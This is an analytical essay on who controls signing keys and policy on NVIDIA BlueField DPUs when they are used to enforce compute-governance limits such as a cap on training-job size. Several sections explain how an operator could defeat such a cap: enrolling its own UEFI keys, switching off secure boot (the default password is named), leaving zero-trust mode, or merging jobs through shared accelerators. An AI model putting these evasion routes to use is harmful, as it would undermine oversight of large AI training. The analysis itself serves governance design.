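# Who should hold the signing keys and set the policy for DPUs used in compute governance

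## What a DPU does and what control of its keys allows

A data processing unit (DPU), also called a SmartNIC, is a network interface card (NIC) with its own processor, memory and firmware, the low-level code that starts and runs a device. It sits inside a server, between the main processors (the host) and the data-centre network, and runs its software independently of the host. Cloud companies use DPUs to isolate customers who share hardware, connect servers to storage and watch for attacks, without relying on software that a customer might control.

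Compute governance is the attempt to regulate artificial intelligence through the hardware that trains and runs it. The largest models need thousands of specialised processors, called accelerators, which constantly exchange data. Much of that traffic leaves each server through a network card, so a data processing unit (DPU), which is a programmable network card, could in principle count, report or block it. But a DPU runs any firmware that carries the right signature, and it applies whatever rules that firmware accepts. Its value for governance therefore depends on who can sign the firmware and who can change the rules.

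### Where the card sits

An AI data centre has two main networks. The north-south network connects servers to users, storage and the outside world. The east-west network connects servers to one another and carries the traffic of a training job spread over many machines. Cloud operators already run their control software for the north-south network on DPUs. For the east-west network, they have mostly used simpler, faster cards configured by software on the host.

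At the CES trade show in 2026, NVIDIA presented BlueField Astra, a design that puts both the north-south and east-west networks under the DPU's control. A BlueField-4 DPU connects directly to each east-west card in its server and programs it without going through the host. NVIDIA says the DPU then "controls all network I/O to and from the compute node", though it doesn't carry all the traffic. In the Vera Rubin NVL72, as NVIDIA described it in August 2026, each compute tray has four east-west paths of 1.6 terabits per second and one north-south path of 0.8, so the DPU installs the rules and the east-west cards enforce them as data passes. NVIDIA's BlueField-4 datasheet limits Astra to select Rubin-generation platforms, which excludes much of the hardware already in use.

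"All network I/O" also excludes NVLink, the direct connection between accelerators in the same rack. The 72 accelerators in an NVL72 rack can exchange data over NVLink without going through a network card, so the card could not enforce a rule about jobs of 50 accelerators. A job of 1,000 accelerators needs at least fourteen such racks, so its traffic has to cross the east-west network.

### The card as a reference monitor

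In computer security, a reference monitor is a component that checks every attempt to use a resource. *SADRA* (Rasifard, Farahani Khojasteh and colleagues, 2026) uses SmartNICs as a reference monitor to control access to remote memory. According to the paper, the card suits this job because every request to another machine passes through it, and because the host, even with a hostile operating system, can submit requests but cannot alter the checks. The prototype moved 89.5 gigabits per second with the checks, against 90 to 91 without them, so enforcement on the card need not slow traffic much.

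James Anderson's original 1972 definition of a reference monitor also required it to be small enough to analyse completely. A BlueField-4, which runs several services at once on a 64-core processor, is far from meeting that requirement. An outsider would have to read a lot of code to know what the card will do.

The two properties protect the card from the host but not from whoever maintains the card, which is a bigger problem for governance. Rasifard and colleagues include the cryptographic keys, and any firmware or management component that can modify the card's security state, in the part of the system that has to be trustworthy, and they assume that all of it works correctly. That is reasonable in a cloud, where the operator runs the card and the tenant (the customer renting the server) is the possible attacker. Amazon's Nitro cards protect tenants on this model. In compute governance,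 however, the operator may be the party that the rule is meant to bind.

### How a card decides what to run

A digital signature uses two mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. To sign a file, the owner of the keys computes the file's hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes) and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature, which cannot feasibly be forged without the private key. A device's signing key is the private key that must be used to sign firmware before the device will run it.

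For this to work, the device needs a reliable copy of the public key, or at least a way of recognising it. Manufacturers commonly burn a hash of the key into on-chip fuses, which cannot be reset once blown. These fuses and a small program in read-only memory make up the root of trust. At power-on, the program reads the first piece of firmware and the public key that comes with it, checks that the key's hash matches the fuses, and then uses the key to check the firmware's signature. If both checks pass, the firmware runs and checks the next piece in the same way, and so on up the chain. This process is called secure boot, and Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Launches BlueField-4 DPU* lists it among that card's features.

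Secure boot verifies who approved the firmware but not its quality, so an old version with a known vulnerability still has a valid signature. Rollback protection stops the device from running such old versions. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a form in which the device runs only firmware whose version number exceeds a value in secure memory. If version 8 introduces a governance rule and the stored value rises to 7, an operator cannot escape the rule by reinstalling version 7.

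An attacker with physical possession of the card may be able to run unsigned firmware without the signing key. Petrie and Aarne describe voltage glitching, in which an attacker disturbs the power supply at the exact moment of the signature check so that unsigned firmware passes. Being the only holder of the signing key gives little protection against such an attacker unless the hardware resists tampering.

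Attestation lets an outsider find out what a device is running. The device hashes its firmware and settings and signs the hashes with its own private key, called its identity key. The signed report normally includes a fresh random number from the person checking, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using signed measurements of this kind to report how much computation an accelerator has done. The person checking also needs a certificate showing that the identity key belongs to a real card, because a program imitating a card could sign a report too, and a list of the hashes of acceptable firmware. An unfamiliar hash shows that the firmware has changed but not what the new version does.

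### A rule for a 10,000-accelerator cluster

Suppose an operator runs a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, and a law or treaty requires its DPUs to block any job that uses more than 1,000 accelerators unless the job has a permit. The permit is a signed statement that names the job and allows it to exceed the limit.

A single card cannot measure the size of a job by watching its own traffic, since, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, network cards receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. The operator would have to declare the members of each job in advance. Petrie and Aarne give a procedure that fits. The operator declares which devices will communicate, each card obtains approval and the public keys of its approved partners, and the cards then send one another the session keys that encrypt the job's traffic. To apply the rule, each card would count the accelerators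 on the declared list. If the list, call it *J*, has more than 1,000 members and no valid permit for *J* is present, the card withholds its session key and the job cannot communicate:

allow traffic within *J* only if |*J*| ≤ 1,000 or a valid permit for *J* exists.

No accelerator may belong to two jobs at once, because it could connect them. O'Gara and colleagues describe an attack of this kind, in which a few compromised devices carry averaged gradients (the updates that a model learns from) between officially separate clusters. Ten jobs of 1,000 accelerators each might then train one model. Better methods of training over slow connections will make the attack easier, which weakens the rule no matter who holds the keys. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary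 internet speeds.

Nobody appears to have deployed such a rule, though the idea is a few years old. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discussed "compute caps" that would limit communication beyond a pre-authorised number of chips, and O'Gara and colleagues later proposed an adjustable cap very close to the example here. In April 2026, Ansari rated networking limits built into the chips themselves as speculative and limits imposed by external infrastructure as near-term, meaning that the latter need engineering work but no fundamental research. A DPU is arguably closer to this second case. Network-level verification was also still at the design stage in June 2026, when *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specified a gateway for the edge of a data centre and estimated the cost of developing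 a demonstration device. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* expected to release its first design profile only in late 2026.

The closest system in actual use tracks chips but does not limit the size of the jobs they run. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where those chips are. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. The Chip Security Act, still a bill when The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* described it, would likewise make chipmakers track location but would not limit job size.

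### Five powers over the rule

"Holding the keys" to the cluster's DPUs could mean any of five things.

The power to sign firmware is the broadest. Its holder can release a version that leaves out the count, exempts a favoured customer, or displays the limit as active without enforcing it. The holder could also block every job on the cluster. All the other controls depend on firmware, because it reads the policy, checks the permit and compares the licence with the clock. Attestation restrains a firmware signer, but only if code the signer cannot change takes the measurement and outsiders compare the hash with versions they have examined.

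Policy authority is the power to set or change the rules that the firmware applies. Its holder could cut the limit from 1,000 to 100, or raise it to 20,000, which is too high to ever restrict this cluster. If the policy also names the key that makes a permit valid, the same holder decides who grants exceptions. These changes don't require new firmware, because a card can accept policy files signed with a separate key. The firmware can still restrict the policy holder. For example, if it accepts no figure above 1,000, the holder can tighten the rule but can relax it only by permit.

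A third power is certifying identity keys, which determines which devices count as genuine. The certifier cannot change the 1,000-accelerator limit, but could certify a software imitation that reports the correct firmware and limit while the real card does something else. Because the cards count entries on a list of certified devices, a dishonest certifier could also let one identity represent ten accelerators, so that a job using the whole cluster would pass as a job of 1,000. The certifier could also shut genuine cards out of every job by refusing to certify them.

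Operating licences are signed, expiring permissions without which a device stops or restricts its work. A licence covers everything the card does, whereas a permit covers one oversized job. If the issuer does nothing, the licences lapse, and a job on 50 accelerators stops along with the large ones. Expiry can also slow a device instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, the research organisation, in which an unlicensed accelerator falls back to 1% of its performance. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing licences only after auditors receive evidence of compliance. The issuer could then press the operator to respect the limit without being able to change the limit or the code.

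The last power is the ability to change who holds the other four. Whoever has it could transfer policy authority from a regulator to the operator, who could then set any limit it liked. Such a change is easy to overlook because it can be part of an ordinary update. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could modify the rules for accepting future updates. Fuses limit this power. If a card has one fused fingerprint and no spare, nobody can replace the root signing key without replacing the hardware, though the holder of that key can still delegate routine signing.

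Different parties can hold each of these powers. On the example cluster, the vendor could sign firmware, a regulator could set the limit, an independent laboratory could certify identity keys, and an international agency could issue the licences. Any change to the arrangement could require consent from all four. Each party would have its own key pair, and the firmware would check each kind of message against the matching public key. Existing products and proposals already divide some of these powers. NVIDIA supplies BlueField cards and much of their software, while cloud operators set the network policies, which NVIDIA says tenants cannot alter. O'Gara and colleagues propose that any change to the cap require authorisation from a trusted entity such as a regulator. Petrie and Aarne expect that the manufacturer would normally provide the table of device keys, but they prefer a multilateral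 service for agreements between states.

Four kinds of holder could have some or all of these powers. The vendor, such as NVIDIA, designs and sells the card and writes its firmware. The operator owns and runs the servers, and bears the losses when a bad update or an expired licence stops them. A regulator is a public authority that can compel the operator by law but does not normally build or run the hardware. A neutral or shared body would hold keys for parties that do not trust one another. It might use k-of-n approval, in which an update is valid only if at least k of n named key holders sign it.

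## Who controls the keys on NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs today

NVIDIA and the operator already divide most of the control over signing keys and policy on BlueField cards. NVIDIA signs the firmware that starts the card. The operator controls almost everything that runs after that, including the network rules. Microsoft also has a built-in role, because the card's standard operating system starts with a program that Microsoft signs. No regulator or neutral body has a built-in role.

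### The key in the fuses

A BlueField card has Arm cores that run their own copy of Linux. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, a secured card starts with the usual chain of signature checks, which begins with code in read-only memory and a key hash in the chip's fuses. If a check fails, the card halts or enters a special state. Secured cards arrive with the hash in the fuses and with firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

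The operator's own software runs on top of what NVIDIA calls the pre-boot code. This consists of Arm trusted firmware, which prepares the processor, and UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface), which finds an operating system and starts it. To update the pre-boot code, the operator downloads a signed package from NVIDIA, called a capsule, runs a command on the card and reboots. According to NVIDIA's *Updating Platform Firmware*, UEFI verifies the capsule before writing the new code to the card's storage. When the card starts, the read-only code then checks the stored code against the fuses. If an operator wrote modified pre-boot code to the card some other way, that code would still fail the second check.

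NVIDIA gives operators no documented way to replace the hash in the fuses. The NVIDIA manual for version 4.16.0 of the BlueField software has two pages under "Secure Boot", one on configuring UEFI and one on updating firmware. Recent editions of both pages contain no procedure for changing the fused hash. The operator also cannot switch off this level of checking. The Linux kernel's notes on the BlueField driver, *sysfs platform mellanox bootctl*, define a chip in the "GA Secured" state as secure and "not able to change state".

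The same kernel notes list several possible states for the key fuses, including "not burnt and free to use", so at least some chips may have space for another key. They also define an earlier "Production" state from which a chip can still become secured. A very large customer could perhaps persuade NVIDIA to supply unfused chips or burn in a different key, and this would not appear in the public manual. For an ordinary buyer, though, NVIDIA holds the root key for the life of the card.

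Even the "GA Secured" label has been unreliable. The *mlxbf-bootctl* bug report on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, describes BlueField-3 cards that used development keys but appeared as "GA Secured" because of a gap in the driver. The corrected driver labels them "Secured (development)". Companies use development keys for testing and often guard them less closely than production keys. An inspector who relied on the old label could have wrongly concluded that a card accepted only NVIDIA's production firmware.

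### Microsoft and the other signers

UEFI has its own secure boot, separate from the check against the fuses. It covers the software that starts after the pre-boot code, beginning with the operating system's loader (the program that starts the operating system). UEFI stores its trusted certificates at three levels:

- The platform key belongs to whoever controls the UEFI secure boot settings, and it authorises changes to the level below.
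- The key-exchange key authorises changes to the list of accepted signers.
- The allowed-signature database, usually written "db", is that list. UEFI starts a program only if the program's signature matches a certificate or hash in it.

According to NVIDIA's *UEFI Secure Boot*, a card comes with an NVIDIA certificate at each level and a Microsoft certificate in the db. BlueField needs the Microsoft certificate because its standard operating system, Ubuntu Linux, starts through a small loader called shim. Microsoft signs shim so that Linux can start on computers that trust Microsoft's certificate.

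*Security*, part of an NVIDIA troubleshooting guide, says that the Arm side of the card will not boot with UEFI secure boot on if the Microsoft certificate is missing or corrupted. The guide's remedy is to restore the certificate through the card's baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer for remote management, using a recovery image that the operator should have prepared beforehand. The typical db shown in the guide contains two NVIDIA certificates and one each from Microsoft, VMware and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, so four companies can sign software that such a card will start.

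The default settings therefore do not tie the card to NVIDIA's software. NVIDIA says the Microsoft certificate allows any suitable loader signed by Microsoft to run, and its manual has a page on installing popular Linux distributions. If the 1,000-accelerator limit existed only as a program in NVIDIA's Ubuntu image, an operator could remove it by installing a different Linux distribution, without enrolling a new key.

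NVIDIA can also offer additional signers. Version 4.16.0 of the BlueField software includes an NVIDIA-signed capsule that adds a certificate for Red Hat's version of Linux, according to NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features*. The operator still decides whether to install the capsule.

### What the operator can change

NVIDIA describes three ways for an operator to run its own software while leaving UEFI secure boot on.

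| Method | What the operator can run | Whose approval it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft signs the operator's loader | A custom kernel and modules, signed with keys that the loader contains | Microsoft |
| The operator adds its own key to shim | A custom kernel or modules, but not a custom loader | Microsoft or NVIDIA, which sign the loader |
| The operator adds its own keys to the UEFI databases | A custom loader, kernel and other UEFI programs | Nobody, above the pre-boot code |

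The third method gives the operator the most control. The operator turns UEFI secure boot off, then replaces the certificates at all three levels with its own. Installing the new platform key turns secure boot back on. From then on, a capsule that changes the keys must be signed with one of the operator's existing keys. NVIDIA tells operators to keep its certificates in the database if they want UEFI to accept its firmware capsules while secure boot is on. An operator that removes those certificates therefore blocks NVIDIA's normal route for updating the pre-boot code, even though the fuses still require NVIDIA's signature on that code.

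The operator can also turn off UEFI secure boot, either by unticking a box in the card's password-protected boot menu (the default password is "bluefield") or by sending a request to the BMC through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers, and rebooting the Arm side twice. NVIDIA advises against leaving secure boot off permanently on production systems, but the operator can do so without its permission. The card still checks its pre-boot code against the fuses, so it needs NVIDIA's pre-boot code but will start any operating system.

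NVIDIA describes the methods that require working through the boot menu on each card as "not scalable". But according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes Change Log History*, version 4.5.0 added support for changing all UEFI secure boot settings remotely through Redfish, including enrolling the user's own keys. The operator of the 10,000-accelerator cluster could write one script and run it on every card.

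### Whom zero-trust mode shuts out

UEFI's keys determine which software runs on the card, while the card's operating mode determines who can manage it. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* lists three modes. In NIC mode, the Arm cores of a BlueField-3 are inactive and the card works as an ordinary network adapter. In DPU mode, the default for cards sold as DPUs, the Arm cores control the network hardware, and the host has no network access until a software switch on those cores has loaded its rules. The switch can examine the first packet of each new connection and then program the hardware to handle the rest, so the Arm cores can apply a rule about which connections to allow without processing all of the traffic.

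Ordinary DPU mode still trusts the host. By default, an administrator there can change the card to NIC mode with one command, followed by a power cycle. On a BlueField-3 this turns off the cores on which the rule runs. An operator can block that command, but the simplest protection is zero-trust mode, a restricted form of DPU mode. It can stop the host from doing any of the following:

- taking ownership of a network port
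- reading the card's hardware counters
- using its tracer, a diagnostic function
- using RShim, an interface through which the host can send the card a new boot image
- writing new firmware to the card.

NVIDIA gives the data-centre administrator full control of the card through the Arm cores or the BMC, so that administrator can turn off zero-trust mode, while the host's administrator cannot. One command on the card's operating system returns the card to ordinary DPU mode, and according to NVIDIA's table of permissions, nobody can block this option. After a reset, the data-centre administrator can also switch the card to NIC mode.

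This arrangement makes sense for a cloud provider. A customer who rents a bare-metal server, meaning a whole machine without the provider's virtualisation software, has full administrative rights on the host. The provider needs to keep that customer away from the network rules, and it has no commercial reason to lock itself out. An AI company that runs its own cluster, however, employs both administrators. Zero-trust mode may still protect against an intruder on the host, for instance, but it won't stop the company from changing the rule.

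### Astra brings the training network under the same control

A bare-metal tenant controls the host, so when host software configured the east-west cards, the network that matters most for large training runs was vulnerable even if the provider had isolated the DPU. BlueField Astra removes this vulnerability by having the BlueField-4 configure those cards instead. NVIDIA says the provider sends its policies through a management port on the DPU, separate from the tenant's traffic. Tenants can still use the cards to move data, but they cannot see these settings.

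NVIDIA describes software that finds, configures and updates the DPUs across a data centre as a single system. Astra also coordinates encryption and keys across the two networks. The rule in the running example would need similar coordination, since each card enforces the limit by withholding its session key from an unapproved job.

Astra therefore makes a limit on job size considerably easier to build, but the operator holds the controls. The operator could centrally raise the limit from 1,000 to 20,000 on every card at once. NVIDIA also promises clearer audit trails, because the policies are on the DPU rather than the host. Those records protect the operator against a tenant who tampers with the host. A regulator would need more than these records, because the operator controls the cards that produce them.

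It is somewhat unclear whether the same key arrangement applies to the BlueField-4. NVIDIA says UEFI secure boot is available on "BlueField-2 and above", which should include the BlueField-4, but the firmware-update instructions give device numbers only for BlueField-2 and BlueField-3. NVIDIA probably still signs the lowest layer on the newer card, but a regulator planning to rely on Astra should ask for confirmation.

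### Changing the 1,000-accelerator limit on a BlueField card

If the limit is part of an ordinary program on the Arm cores, the operator can edit the limit or delete the program without NVIDIA's knowledge. Requiring a regulator's signature on the policy file would not help much, because the operator could replace the program that checks the signature. If UEFI secure boot blocked the replacement, the operator could enrol its own key or turn secure boot off.

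A newer feature has the same weakness. According to NVIDIA, version 4.15.0 lets the operator of a BlueField-3 delay the host's start-up until a custom program confirms that the card's essential services are running. This could prevent a server from joining a job before the limit is active. But the operator supplies the program and can write one that always confirms the services are running, even when they aren't.

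NVIDIA could instead build the limit into firmware that only it can sign. The operator could then not edit the rule or remove it by replacing Ubuntu. A rule that depends on the Arm cores would stop working when a BlueField-3 entered NIC mode, but one in the network hardware's own firmware could continue to work. A regulator's signature on the policy would also become useful, because the operator could not change the code that checks the signature.

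But the operator has to install that firmware. In NVIDIA's published procedures, either the operator downloads an update and runs the installation command, or the server's management controller installs it. For a BlueField-3 in DPU mode, the second route requires the credentials of the card's BMC. None of these procedures lets NVIDIA push firmware to a customer's card. If version 8 adds the limit, an operator that objects can already veto it by continuing to run version 7. Some proposals would make this veto formal by requiring the owner's signature on firmware as well as the vendor's.

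NVIDIA has more influence over cards it has not yet sold. It could ship them with the limit already in the firmware, and an operator who wanted to avoid the limit would then have to find an older signed version that still ran on the card. Rollback protection would prevent that. For cards already in racks, NVIDIA would have to persuade operators to install the update, require it by contract, or include other improvements they want.

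An outsider might be able to detect a refusal through attestation. According to NVIDIA, BlueField attestation has worked since version 4.14.0 with an NVIDIA service that supplies reference measurements, the hashes to expect from genuine software. Version 4.16.0 added a separate measurement for cards in NIC mode, which could help an inspector notice that the operator had turned off the Arm cores. Both features leave the inspector dependent on NVIDIA, which signs the firmware and supplies the list of acceptable hashes. If NVIDIA signed firmware with a secret exemption and added its hash to the list, that firmware would still pass attestation. If the operator had written its own software for the Arm cores, someone other than NVIDIA would have to examine it and publish the reference hashes.

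### The 2026 change of Microsoft certificates

In 2026, an expiring Microsoft certificate tested how much pressure a signer can put on operators. Microsoft was replacing the certificate authority (the key that vouches for other signing keys) that it had used for UEFI since 2011. The change also affected BlueField on the host, which runs a small driver from the card, called an expansion ROM, during start-up. If UEFI secure boot is on, the host checks the driver's signature against its own list of certificates.

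In January 2026, NVIDIA announced in *Customer Affecting Changes* that BlueField-3 firmware version 32.39.5124 would be the last signed under Microsoft's 2011 certificate authority. From February, NVIDIA would use only the 2023 authority. Operators had to add the new certificate to their servers before 27 June 2026, or drivers might fail to load at start-up. NVIDIA issued the same notice for BlueField-2.

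Another version of the notice, in NVIDIA's *Changes and New Feature*, has no deadline. It says the new certificate, which it calls "Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023", is necessary when an operator updates the firmware of a BlueField or ConnectX card. This narrower requirement fits a February 2026 comment on Microsoft's community forum, which said that Microsoft had no plans to revoke the old certificate and that drivers already signed under it would keep working. The comment is weak evidence on its own because the commenter does not appear to speak for Microsoft.

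The change therefore required action from operators that used secure boot on their hosts and wanted the newer firmware. Those that kept the old firmware probably did not need to do anything. It is less clear whether the card's own UEFI database also needed the new certificate, because NVIDIA's instructions concern the host's firmware and operating system. The card's Ubuntu loader also relies on Microsoft's 2011 certificate. A later loader signed only under the 2023 authority would presumably fail unless the operator had also added the new certificate to the card.

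An operator could apparently keep running the January firmware after the June deadline, though it would miss any security fixes in later releases. An expiring operating licence would put much more pressure on the operator.

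## The case for leaving the keys with the vendor

Leaving the signing keys with the vendor would require the least change, because NVIDIA already holds the root key for secured BlueField cards. A government that wanted an unremovable 1,000-accelerator limit on existing cards would need NVIDIA's signature, even if it also involved other bodies.

If the vendor both signed the firmware and chose the limit, a chip company would decide how large a training run may be. Alternatively, a legislature or regulator could set the limit by law, and the vendor would write it into firmware, sign it and maintain it. This split is much easier to defend, because a public authority makes the political choice and the vendor implements it.

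### Knowledge, speed and reach

Suppose a researcher discovers that a BlueField card loses its record of which job it belongs to after a restart, so an operator can put one accelerator in two jobs and combine the jobs into a larger one. NVIDIA has the source code, chip designs and test equipment needed to find the faulty code, correct it without breaking the network functions around it and test the fix on every model of card. A regulator that held the only signing key would still depend on NVIDIA to write the patch, and operators could exploit the flaw while the regulator decided whether to sign it.

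*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, contains the best-known proposal that relies on vendor firmware in this way. It proposes that every data-centre AI chip have a security module that stops the chip from operating unless its firmware is valid and up to date. Users would then have to install the vendor's security fixes to keep their chips running, whereas BlueField operators can currently decline to install NVIDIA's updates. The report is mainly about accelerators, but a network card could contain a similar module.

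Firmware could also provide an early version of the controls before new hardware is ready. CNAS suggested updating exported chips with a basic operating licence tied to the terms of their export licence. It noted that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already have many of the necessary features, and estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to add adequate hardware security. O'Gara and colleagues also think some governance mechanisms may need only new firmware or drivers, and they include network cards among the hardware that could run them.

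CNAS also expected chip companies to do most of the research and development, because the mechanisms have to work in commercial products. That is a reason for vendors to write the code, but they could do so without holding every key. CNAS left open whether the manufacturer or a regulator would issue the licence keys. It also warned that vendors do not typically design commercial security features to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

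A single vendor can reach many operators with one release. If each cloud company wrote its own version of the counting rule, an inspector would have to examine every version, and each could contain different mistakes. With one NVIDIA version, the inspector could examine the code once and then check that every card reported the same hash. However, a faulty release could stop large jobs at all of those companies at about the same time.

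Lawmakers can also question and punish one company more easily than hundreds of operators in different countries. In December 2026, the US Senate Banking Committee called NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to explain how the company's chips had reached China despite export controls. Its chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that NVIDIA preserve all related documents (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

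The same hearing showed a limit of this accountability. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers with NVIDIA chips into China. He denied that NVIDIA had knowingly diverted its technology and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, saying the chips had passed to "our customers' customers' customer". A signing key would not have solved this problem, because it controls which code a card accepts but not where the card goes. Under the 1,000-accelerator rule, NVIDIA could similarly say that it had signed the correct firmware and that a distant customer had failed to install it.

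The vendor also answers mainly to its home government, which is an advantage for an American regulator. But a Chinese operator, or a government negotiating a treaty with the United States, could reasonably see a key held by a US company as within reach of the US government.

### How governance firmware could favour its maker

NVIDIA sells accelerators, switches, network cards and the software that manages them, so it has a commercial interest in how a limit works. It could benefit from details that a regulator might consider purely technical.

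Device certification is one such detail. The example rule counts accelerators on a list of certified devices. If NVIDIA maintained that list, its own accelerators could join automatically, while an AMD accelerator would have to wait until NVIDIA recognised it. NVIDIA could keep AMD's newest products out of approved jobs for months just by certifying them slowly, without writing any code against AMD.

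A regulator could create this advantage by accident. BlueField Astra, which lets the DPU control the training network, works only on select Rubin-generation platforms. A rule that required Astra's features would exclude a cluster of AMD accelerators, even one with BlueField cards in every server. Monitoring requirements could have a similar effect if regulators accepted reports only from NVIDIA's tools. TechSpot describes those tools as already covering every layer of accelerator management, from diagnostics on one machine to job scheduling and monitoring of a whole fleet, and operators would have one more reason to buy the full set.

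Governance firmware could also enforce the vendor's own prices and contracts. O'Gara and colleagues list this among the reasons a company might want such mechanisms. They mention customers who bought large numbers of NVIDIA's gaming processors, which can be cheaper than data-centre processors, and connected them for AI training in breach of NVIDIA's terms of service. Firmware that counts connected accelerators for a regulator could help NVIDIA detect and block such clusters. This gives the vendor a reason to pay for the technology, but customers a reason to distrust it, because the code that protects the public would also protect NVIDIA's profit margins.

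A vendor could charge for the permit-checking function too, or include it only in an expensive software subscription. An operator that declined to pay might then have to stay under 1,000 accelerators even if the regulator had granted it a permit.

Ending support could be even more profitable. Under the CNAS design, a device without current firmware stops working. If NVIDIA stopped updating BlueField-3, the regulator would have to accept old firmware with unpatched flaws or make operators replace the cards, and NVIDIA would sell many of the replacements. Support already differs between generations of accelerator. NVIDIA says its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, supports three generations but offers attestation only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. There may be a good technical reason for leaving out the older Hopper generation, but a law that required this form of attestation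 would still make Hopper accelerators less useful.

The vendor's interest could weaken the limit as well as distort it. A company that earns money from every additional accelerator has little reason to interpret a cap strictly, especially for its largest customers. These incentives are not evidence of misconduct, and there appears to be no public case of NVIDIA using BlueField firmware in any of these ways.

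### The Newag trains

A dispute in Poland shows how hard it can be to prove that a vendor has used firmware against its customers. In 2022, several Impuls trains made by the Polish manufacturer Newag would not start after an independent workshop, SPS, serviced them for a regional railway. SPS could not find a mechanical fault, so it hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to examine the software.

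Michał Kowalczyk, Sergiusz Bazański and Jakub Stępniewicz extracted the code from the trains' control computers, worked out what it did, and presented their findings in December 2023 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. They reported several conditions that would disable a train. One version of the software locked trains that had stood idle for around ten days, as a train might during major maintenance. Another contained the GPS coordinates of workshops, including those of Newag's competitors. The researchers also found an undocumented sequence of cab controls that removed a lock.

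Newag denied ever putting code in its trains to make them fail, and it called the claims slander by competitors. It also suggested that someone else had tampered with the software. The researchers replied that they had not modified the trains' code. Newag later sued the researchers and SPS.

SPS competed with Newag for maintenance work and paid for the original investigation, so it was not neutral. But the researchers reported similar locks in trains that belonged to other operators, which makes tampering by a single workshop less likely. The workshop coordinates are also hard to explain as an ordinary safety feature. The findings are therefore fairly strong evidence that the locks existed, but weaker evidence of who wrote them and why.

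Signed firmware might have helped establish who wrote the trains' software. If the trains had accepted only code with Newag's signature, the signature on each locked train would have shown whether Newag had approved its software, unless someone had stolen the key. But signing would also have stopped SPS or the railway from installing a corrected version. If Newag had also encrypted the firmware, the researchers might never have been able to read it.

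An operator of BlueField cards could face a similar problem if the firmware refused a job that used AMD accelerators and reported a generic network error. The operator would see a fault and probably ask NVIDIA for help. Someone independent would need to read the code to tell whether it was a bug or a deliberate restriction.

### From "no kill switches" to required tracking

NVIDIA has not asked to enforce limits on its customers. It set out its objections in August 2025, after a dispute over the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market. The United States had just lifted its export restrictions on the chip when China's Cyberspace Administration summoned NVIDIA to explain whether the H20 had hidden access points, as Kicevski (2025) reported in *Nvidia Firmly Denies Any Secret Backdoors or Kill Switches in Its GPUs*. US policymakers were considering tracking requirements at the same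 time. NVIDIA published its answer in both English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejected any built-in control that could remotely disable a graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common kind of AI accelerator, without the user's knowledge and consent. NVIDIA argued that such a control would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. But it accepted optional software that the user controls, such as monitoring and patching tools.

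NVIDIA's historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993. The government arranged to hold copies of the keys so that it could decrypt messages. In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze published the design's best-known flaw, which let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The example therefore supports a second objection to mandatory controls, that they may fail to constrain the people they target.

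These arguments work best against a secret or remote off switch. A published rule that blocks only unpermitted jobs of more than 1,000 accelerators is not secret and works without a remote command. But NVIDIA also objected to permanent features beyond the user's control, and a limit that the operator cannot remove would be one. The company's warning about single points of failure also applies to its own signing key, because anyone who stole it could approve malicious firmware for every card that accepts it. NVIDIA accepts this risk for ordinary firmware, so its main disagreement with supporters of governance firmware is about whether signed code should ever act against the owner's wishes.

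In December 2025, NVIDIA announced the monitoring software that became Fleet Intelligence. The company described the service as opt-in, installed by the customer and unable to change how a GPU works. It also repeated that its GPUs had no tracking hardware or kill switches. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reported that the software could still show which country a chip was in.

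By May 2026, NVIDIA was offering the service free to all owners of its data-centre GPUs. A small program on each server collects data and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA's verification service checks each GPU's attestation and returns a pass or fail. The product description explains this check in some detail but gives no method for establishing location. The method matters because the operator controls the server that runs the program, and an operator hiding smuggled chips would have reason to falsify their location.

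NVIDIA was still avoiding public support for mandatory tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said in private that they could certainly do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Foster said they had never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

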